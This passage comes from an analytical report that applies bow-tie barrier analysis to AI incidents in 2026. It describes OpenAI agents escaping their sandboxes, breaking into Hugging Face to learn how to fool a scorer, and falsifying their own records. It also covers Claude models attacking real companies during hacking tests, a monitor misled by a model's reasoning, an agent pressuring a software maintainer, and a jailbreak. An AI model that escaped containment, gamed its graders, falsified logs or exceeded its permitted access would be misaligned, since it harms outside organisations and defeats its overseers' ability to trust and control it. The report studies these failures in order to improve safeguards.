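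The service also linked the May and July events through training. The agents that re-established the message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents could use the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The rebuild of 6 July erased the old messages but did not undo that training. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

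The repairs also left the service open to both the sandboxes and the internet. OpenAI removed a credential that many runs had shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the requests they could make. But agents found another flaw and got out again at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in the outside investigators' records had started.

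Better separation would probably have made the attack much smaller without preventing every escape. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000 and each had one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out by itself. The probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

With perfect separation, about two agents would get out on average, and each would have to find its own way into Hugging Face. If agents can read about each other's discoveries, only one of them has to find the way. One agent could have escaped without help, so by the strict definition separation was a safeguard against internet access, not a barrier.

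The record of the attack is consistent with this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was also the first to extract secrets from a Hugging Face server. It might have done both alone, but it began looking for credentials after another agent asked for them on the message board. After a second agent reproduced and shared the first agent's method, hundreds more joined the attack.

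### Two top events

The top event in a bow-tie diagram of this case could be either "an agent reaches the internet without permission" or "an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems".

| Barrier | Top event: internet access | Top event: access to another organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | Prevention | Prevention |
| Direct outbound control | Prevention | Prevention |
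| Restrictions on the package service | Prevention | Prevention |
| Alerting with the decision to stop, once an agent is online | Mitigation | Prevention |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Mitigation | Prevention |
| Hugging Face's detection and containment | Mitigation | Mitigation |

If the top event is internet access, OpenAI had already lost control on 26 May, 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the alert of 27 June belongs on the right side of the diagram. With this diagram, staff would have had a stronger reason to stop the run than if they had seen only odd behaviour in a test.

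If the top event is access to another organisation, the same alert becomes one more prevention barrier, and an analyst who follows the strict rule against intermediate events leaves the escape to the internet off the diagram. The left side also combines the barriers of two companies, and Hugging Face could not have known how many of OpenAI's had failed.

However, the second diagram includes a path that the first misses. OpenAI allowed some research runs to use the web through a service it controlled. On 13 May an agent in one of these runs used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Because that agent had permission to be online, the first top event never happened. On 26 May agents used more such credentials, through the same service, to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July breach.

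The wording of the second top event also determines when it first happened in July. On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They also used a leaked account at another company to store files. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. If a customer's application counts as "another organisation's systems", the top event happened two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

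OpenAI would do best to draw both diagrams and link them. The first shows the last point at which the company could have contained the problem on its own. The second covers agents that are allowed online and misuse that access.

### "No direct internet access" and "no route to the internet"

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". A week later it added that the environment had not given the models "direct Internet access". As far as anyone has reported, that is true. The outbound control blocked the attempt of 9 July, which slightly supports the claim.

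The breach disproves a different claim, that the agents had no route to the internet. In safety-case terms, this is a claim about coverage, and it requires different evidence. An engineer can check for a direct connection in the sandbox's own network settings, but to check for a route, the engineer has to list every system the sandbox can contact, then every system those can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. There is a route if the list includes the internet.

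The search would have taken two steps, from the sandbox to the package service and from the service to the internet. The engineer could have found this path without knowing about any hidden flaw, because OpenAI had deliberately connected the service to the internet. Only the service's rules about what it would fetch kept the agents in, and those rules were a weak barrier against agents whose job was to find flaws in software.

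These statements came after the breach, so they don't show which claim OpenAI's staff had relied on beforehand. OpenAI has since adopted something closer to the stronger claim. Its technical controls must now deny high-risk work any "direct or transitive" (through another system) internet access.

The new rule exempts a service that provides stored copies of web content for work that needs them. OpenAI should make a separate claim about what agents can do through that service. In May, agents used the earlier web service to send requests that changed things on Hugging Face, as well as requests that only read pages.

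### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

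OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most entries were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. With each split file counted once, the entries amount to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied much of it.

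The first transcripts OpenAI supplied would have given a misleading picture on their own. Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much fuller set, the investigators first discovered that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

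The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The scope included which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed. It excluded the May events, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's response.

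That exclusion matters a great deal for barrier analysis because the outside investigation offers no independent check on why staff let the June run continue, how well the outbound control worked or whether any alert sounded between 8 and 13 July. Those findings rest on OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was advising OpenAI. The outside investigation is still good evidence about the threat and about how agents got round the separation between runs.

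OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for the general scope and terms of their work. It let them quote thirty of the more than one hundred passages of the agents' original reasoning in their private version, and they paraphrased the rest. They state that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgments in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their findings for it, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate inquiries would be.

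On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The reports of 26 August contain less than he asked for, and their summaries and extracts are not enough for a reader to repeat the analysis.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

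On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The technical report in August gave much the same explanation.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

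The investigators used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
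| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might look for another agent's record to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

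OpenAI's shorter account comes closer to their view. In it, OpenAI says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. The remaining difference is mostly in emphasis, but it affects what OpenAI should do about the threat. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if agents wanted answers but do little if they wanted to deceive a scorer. Giving agents a safe way to report that a task is impossible would help in both cases. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

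### Records the agents could alter

The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer also affected the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of an action. A transcript might show a result that the command never produced, or a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out because a successful deception of this kind would be hard to see.

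OpenAI describes the same behaviour differently, saying that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two statements may be compatible. Graders and monitors might read a record that agents couldn't reach. OpenAI might also mean that no agent edited the log afterwards. Wijk and colleagues likewise found no successful edits to earlier entries. A complete, unedited log can still contain a false result if the agent falsified the result before the system recorded it. It is unclear from either account which logs OpenAI meant.

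In the earlier chat assistant example, investigators could trust the log because the suspect had no access to it. Here, the agents controlled part of the system that produced the record. Investigators should therefore check whether the agents could have changed each record, and look for a second record that the agents couldn't change. The commands in a transcript are weaker evidence than the network traffic they caused, if a separate system recorded that traffic.

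Agents may be able to reach even separate systems. By 13 July they had administrator rights over the package service that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or change messages but saw none succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way. On 19 July agents also read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, but OpenAI doesn't report any interference with the tool.

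To estimate how much of the record was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of six more. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The test provides little evidence of whether the transcripts were accurate.

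The analysis had a similar weakness because the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. There were 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens each, which was too much for people to read. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have.

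The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible comes from Hugging Face's own investigation and doesn't depend on the agents' account of what they did. On 20 July OpenAI gave Hugging Face the credentials it had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

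## Past records that reveal missing or disabled safeguards

Hugging Face noticed the intruders on its servers, so investigators had an event to trace back to its causes. But failures often go unnoticed. A filter can be off for months while nobody asks for anything dangerous, and an agent can break into a company without the staff ever finding out. Searching the surviving records can still reveal these failures.

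A company looking for missing or disabled safeguards first chooses a set of past records, such as every transcript from a year of tests, and runs a program over them to flag the suspicious ones. People or a more capable model then read what the program flagged. The search can reveal a barrier that was missing or switched off even though no alarm sounded. It can also show how often something went wrong relative to the number of opportunities, which an investigation of one incident can't.

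A search of past records can't find anything that nobody recorded or that lies outside the chosen set of records, and the search program will miss some of what it is looking for. Even a complete record covers only what the system could observe. For example, a chat log may show that someone received instructions for a weapon, but not whether they tried to build it.

### Anthropic's search of its hacking tests

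On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day had found six in which Claude had broken into real systems.

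All six took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue. The six runs made up three incidents:

- **Opus 4.7**, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of the company's data.
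- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

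The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs out of 141,006 is one in 23,501. That total includes every run in which Anthropic thought a connection was possible, so the rate at which Claude attacks real systems could be much higher among runs with a live connection.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 had entered another organisation's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information. The July search missed it because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation organisation that had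 helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The July search went wrong before anyone read a transcript, because Anthropic had selected runs by whether it believed they could reach the internet, and a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

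Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that caught 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The search's designers also knew what those four looked like, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

### Which barriers failed

Anthropic doesn't use bow-ties in its account, but its findings fit the same barrier states:

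| Barrier | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Missing, or bypassed where a model went through another machine | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet was reachable |
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Switched off | Anthropic disabled them to measure the models' full ability |
| Live monitoring able to stop a run | Missing | Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
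| Command for abandoning the task | Switched off, in the January incident | A fault in the test software stopped the command from working |
| The models' own restraint | Overcome | Only the research model stopped by itself, and only after breaking in |

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the Opus 4.7 runs, isolation was missing because the model's container had a direct internet connection. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. In that case, an engineer who checked only the model's own machine would probably have found nothing wrong, as with the package service in OpenAI's tests.

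Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched its classifiers off on purpose. It later ran several safeguards on the recorded transcripts, a procedure called a *replay*. Its classifiers would have blocked all three July incidents, but they were triggered almost immediately by instructions that described a hacking exercise, so they would have blocked a properly isolated test just as quickly. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model reached the internet.

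Two other safeguards gave less consistent results. One is a classifier in Anthropic's coding product that checks each action before the agent takes it. In the replay, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the last rate may be low because the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

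The other, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only what the model did, the figure rose to about 50%. Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken argument caused both the model's restraint and the safeguard meant to catch its misbehavior to fail.

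### What the models did with an open connection

The prompt said there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. Both were degradation factors for the models' restraint because they made it easier to mistake real systems for parts of the exercise. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It found some encouragement in the fact that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

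The September assessment is less favourable to the models. Researchers restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, letting it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been due to chance, and the July account drew too strong a conclusion from one transcript.

Restarting a model from a recorded moment also lets researchers change one thing and see whether its behaviour changes. They found different weaknesses in the three models:

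- **Mythos 5** disregarded evidence that its surroundings were real. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the incident separately, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident it had clearly done so for about 1%. When researchers added further signs of reality just before it committed to the attack, it said far more often that the target might be real (about 88% of the time, up from 11%), but it took the harmful step about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by that route.
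- **Opus 4.7** usually knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. It went on to interact with the company's site in about 69% of restarts. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.
- **The research model** found it hard to give up. When researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

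The incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6 supports the last finding. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times before the session ended. A working command would probably have prevented the incident, even with the internet connection open.

These experiments don't measure how often the same thing would happen in a new run. Each restarted model inherits a long record of its own earlier actions, which may push it to continue. The researchers saw this with Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the named systems came last in the record, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. The researchers also relied on other models to classify most of the results.

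### The audit that gave no warning

Anthropic audits its models for harmful tendencies before release, and this audit, like red teaming, isn't a barrier. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but the audit did not reveal that Mythos 5 might do something this extreme.

The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models also did so, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Every model that misbehaved had concluded that something about its surroundings was fake, and in these tests it was right. The results show that the auditors could have detected the tendency with a suitable exercise, but they aren't estimates of how often the models would attack real systems.

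Anthropic also found a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without tasks in which the only rewarded response to a genuine obstacle was to stop. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse in the safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake. An investigator who looked only at the open network connection would not have found this decision.

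### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in July 2026, although its agents were meant to have internet access. It carried out 122 runs with the anti-hacking classifiers switched off, and in 10 of them agents took 19 unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

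Network isolation has no state here because the institute never meant it to be on the path. The remaining barriers were the model's own restraint and any supervision that could stop a run. Listing "no isolation" as a failure would be a criticism of the test's design, possibly a fair one, rather than a finding about a barrier.

The institute's figures are also easier to interpret than Anthropic's six in 141,006, because internet access was part of the test. Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. Runs are a better basis for this calculation than the 19 actions, because an agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do so again in the same run.

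The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, but this doesn't mean that Claude behaved that much worse in the institute's tests, because in many of Anthropic's runs the models may have had no way out, or no need to look for one to solve their task.

### Criticism and outside review

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He pointed out that the April intrusion had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

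Anthropic's own account largely supports him. Its staff found three incidents within a day of starting to look, so the transcripts had contained enough evidence and the company had lacked a routine for searching them. The January incident took about seven months to find.

Casar also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone had kept and reviewed the network logs. These questions are useful in a barrier analysis because a check for outside traffic could have revealed the missing isolation before any model attacked anyone.

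Anthropic replied that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Casar objected that outsiders couldn't test this without the logs. Anthropic has since published the replay results and a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can examine the most serious case in some detail. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the organisations affected. In its September assessment, Anthropic also answered another of Casar's questions, whether the three incidents were the only ones.

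METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR has since published two other reports on Anthropic, but neither independently checks what happened in the test environments. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of a company report, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. METR's 5 November report covers how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

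### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, also disclosed a failure with no known victim. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

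The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the barrier that blocked dangerous conversations and the logging that might have exposed the problem. If the company had checked the log, it would have found no dangerous conversations and might have concluded that contractors were behaving well.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic discovered the 11-month security gap after publishing its previous risk report in February. Because the raw conversations still existed, the company could have Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few that could have had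 either a harmless or a harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The evidence for this is reasonable but depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would tell Anthropic little. Suppose staff read 300 of them and found no misuse. If 1% of all exchanges involved misuse, the chance of such a result would be

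0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The sample would therefore show only that misuse probably didn't exceed 1%, or 1.33 million of the 133 million exchanges. The red-teaming conversations would be a better test. If Anthropic knows which of them contained dangerous requests, it can count how many of those Sonnet 5 flagged. That test would still be imperfect, because a contractor who wanted a weapon might write differently from a professional tester.

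The classifiers were switched off on the contractor platforms, so a large group of users could reach the company's protected models by a route the classifiers didn't cover. Any claim that the classifiers checked all use of those models was therefore false from the first day, whether or not anyone asked for a weapon.

It also shows why a company should examine the list of routes as well as the barriers on each one. The February report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Its reasoning about the classifiers could have been sound for customers, but it left out 50,000 contractors. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable group of attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic believes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

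As a result, Anthropic now rates the February risk as low, not very low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that this correction applies to chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form, not to the separate category of novel weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating from very low to low for harm from models acting against their developers' intentions, but it attributed that change to the hacking incidents. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty.

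The correction is justified even without a known attack. The search gave some evidence that few contractors had tried to get help with a weapon, but the February estimate had also assumed a barrier that was not there. Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely, which is reasonable because nobody noticed this one for eleven months.

### How industry pools barrier data

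Searching old records after a scare to learn about barriers is slow, but some industrial companies record incidents in a form that makes the search easier. In *scenario-based incident registration*, the person reporting an event selects the matching path on a bow-tie the company has already drawn, then marks how each barrier on that path performed. Everyone uses the same barrier names, so the company can add up the results from different sites.

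The method works for *near misses*, which are events that went partway along a path to harm but stopped before reaching it. Suppose a delivery to the petrol tank is too large, the operator doesn't notice, and the switch shuts the valve. A conventional report might record only that nothing spilled, while the registered version counts one failure by the operator and one success by the switch. After a few hundred reports, the company can tell whether operators at one terminal miss more oversized deliveries than operators elsewhere.

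Near misses can also reveal an impaired barrier before it leads to an accident. The US Chemical Safety Board found that in the years before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people, there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same blowdown stack. Liquid had also risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. Each was an opportunity to ask why the level control and alarms had not prevented it, as investigators did after the explosion.

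A company can investigate an impaired barrier in this way before even a near miss occurs. If a technician finds the tank's level switch disconnected, investigators can assign it the state "switched off" and ask why, just as they would after a spill. They can also check which other barriers were protecting the tank while the switch was disconnected. Anthropic's classifier gap would warrant the same investigation.

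Most organisations also have years of written reports that nobody linked to a bow-tie. Ricketts has worked on extracting information about how barriers performed from *occurrence reports*, the accounts that staff write when something goes wrong. This requires a reader or a program to recognise the same barrier under different names and decide from the wording whether it worked. For example, "High-level trip did not activate" and "the inlet stayed open after the float rose" may describe the same failure.

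Silence is harder to interpret than wording. If a report on an overflow doesn't mention the switch, the switch may have been missing, or it may have failed without the writer thinking of it. Successes are also less likely to appear than failures. Suppose a switch is needed 100 times and fails twice. Staff report both failures but only 10 of the 98 successes. Anyone who calculates the failure rate from the reports will get

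2 ÷ (2 + 10) ≈ 17%,

although the true rate is 2%. Reports like these are good evidence of how a barrier can fail, and poor evidence of how often it does.

Routine tests help with this problem because testers record successes as well as failures. Norway's offshore safety regulator collects yearly counts of tests and failures for barriers such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, so it can compare installations. A test can still miss conditions that arise only in a real emergency. AI companies have an advantage because their systems can log every message a barrier checks, as long as the setting that disables the barrier doesn't also disable the logging.

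### What AI incident databases leave out

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news articles and other public accounts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. These collections show what kinds of harm occur and which systems are involved, but journalists rarely learn whether a filter was switched off or misjudged a message.

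A database that relies on public reports would not have helped with the failures in this section before the companies disclosed them. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they had nothing to report. The classifier gap produced no known harm, and nobody outside the company could have observed it. An entry written on the day Hugging Face announced its breach could not have covered OpenAI's barriers, because nobody had yet connected the two companies' incidents.

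The companies' own disclosures are much more useful. An analyst can use Anthropic's posts to identify the path in each hacking incident, assign most of the barrier states and see how long detection took. Rates are harder to get. To compare the restraint of different models, for example, an analyst would need the number of runs in which each model had both a live connection and a task it couldn't solve, which can't be worked out from the total of 141,006.

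Pooling such data would also require companies to agree on what counts as one barrier. If one company reports its input and output filters separately and another reports them together as "classifiers", their failure counts aren't comparable. Each entry in a shared record could be short, listing the path, each barrier and its state, the reason for that state, how many times the barrier was needed, and how someone discovered the failure. The record should include failures that harmed no one, or it would exclude the classifier gap.

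Companies have reasons not to publish records of missing or disabled safeguards. An attacker could exploit a safeguard that is still switched off, and a regulator or court could use the record against the company that supplied it. Aviation partly addresses this problem through a reporting system that NASA has run since the 1970s for pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the aviation regulator offers reporters limited protection from penalties. Removing names would hide much less in AI, because there are only a few large developers and the details of an incident would often identify the company.

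## Jailbreaks and controlled tests of single safeguards

A company can publish a detailed account of an attack without revealing which barrier caught it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

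### The espionage campaign

If the top event is "Claude starts attacking a real organisation", the public record supports these states:

| Barrier | Type | State | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prevention | Overcome | The group got Claude to take part despite its training |
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Prevention | Not established | Anthropic improved them afterwards |
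| Detection with account bans | Mitigation | Held against further use of the banned accounts, too late for completed break-ins | The sustained activity led to detection, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days |
| The targets' own defences | Mitigation | Overcome in a handful of cases, otherwise not established | Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins |

The classifiers may have been missing from Claude Code, they may have judged the messages harmless, or they may have flagged messages without blocking them. Each fault would need a different fix, and Anthropic's promise of better classifiers doesn't show which one the company found.

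Anthropic gives little more detail about the barrier that worked. It doesn't say whether a program or a person first noticed the activity, or how long the group had been at work by then, only that the group avoided notice for "long enough to launch their campaign". The ten days run from detection, not from the first attack, so they can't be used to test a claim about how quickly Anthropic responds to misuse. An investigator would need to know when the first malicious session took place, when the first alert was raised and when someone read it.

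Anthropic may have confirmed so few break-ins because most of the targets' defences held, because the bans came in time, or because it sees only how people use Claude and couldn't confirm other break-ins. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This hindered the attackers, but it isn't a barrier, because nobody can rely on the next model to make the same mistakes.

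### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of one of Anthropic's main products for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had also given a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone.

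Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the suspension order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government's reasoning is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

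Anthropic disputes that the failure was serious. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it considers the behaviour the Amazon researchers unlocked a borderline case within that margin. The researchers obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

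If Anthropic is right, the researchers got past the classifiers but didn't disprove the most important claim, that the safeguards keep the model's unusual hacking abilities from the public. Someone who understood the claim as "Fable 5 blocks all hacking requests" would conclude from the same evidence that it was false. The comparison with other models helps estimate how much harm the failure could have caused, but it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work.

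Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique, so the figure is poor evidence of how well it blocks others. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but this opinion is second-hand and comes with no miss rate.

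The state of one mitigation barrier, monitoring, is also unknown. Anthropic had said it would combine its classifiers with monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason. Anthropic doesn't say in either post whether the monitoring detected the researchers' work before their report reached the government.

### Ways to isolate one barrier

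Neither incident provides a miss rate for a single barrier. A developer can measure that rate by scoring each stage separately, removing or restoring one safeguard, or replaying a past incident.

To score each barrier in the chat assistant from earlier sections separately, the company would run every barrier on every test request, including requests that an earlier barrier would have blocked. It would record the input filter's score, the model's unfiltered answer and the output filter's score for that answer. It could then count how many requests got past each barrier and how many got past several, without assuming that the barriers fail independently. The weakness of this method is that the requests are fixed, whereas real attackers reword a request after a refusal.

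In a *removal test*, the company switches off one safeguard and leaves the others on. In a *restoration test*, it starts without the safeguard and adds it. Suppose the company sends the assistant 1,000 dangerous requests, with refusal training in place throughout:

| Filters in use | Dangerous answers that reach the tester |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Input filter only | 12 |
| Output filter only | 10 |
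| Both | 9 |

Adding the output filter to an assistant with no filters prevents 90 of 100 dangerous answers. Removing it from the fully protected assistant lets through only three more, because the input filter already catches most of the same cases. The output filter's measured effect therefore depends on which other safeguards are in place.

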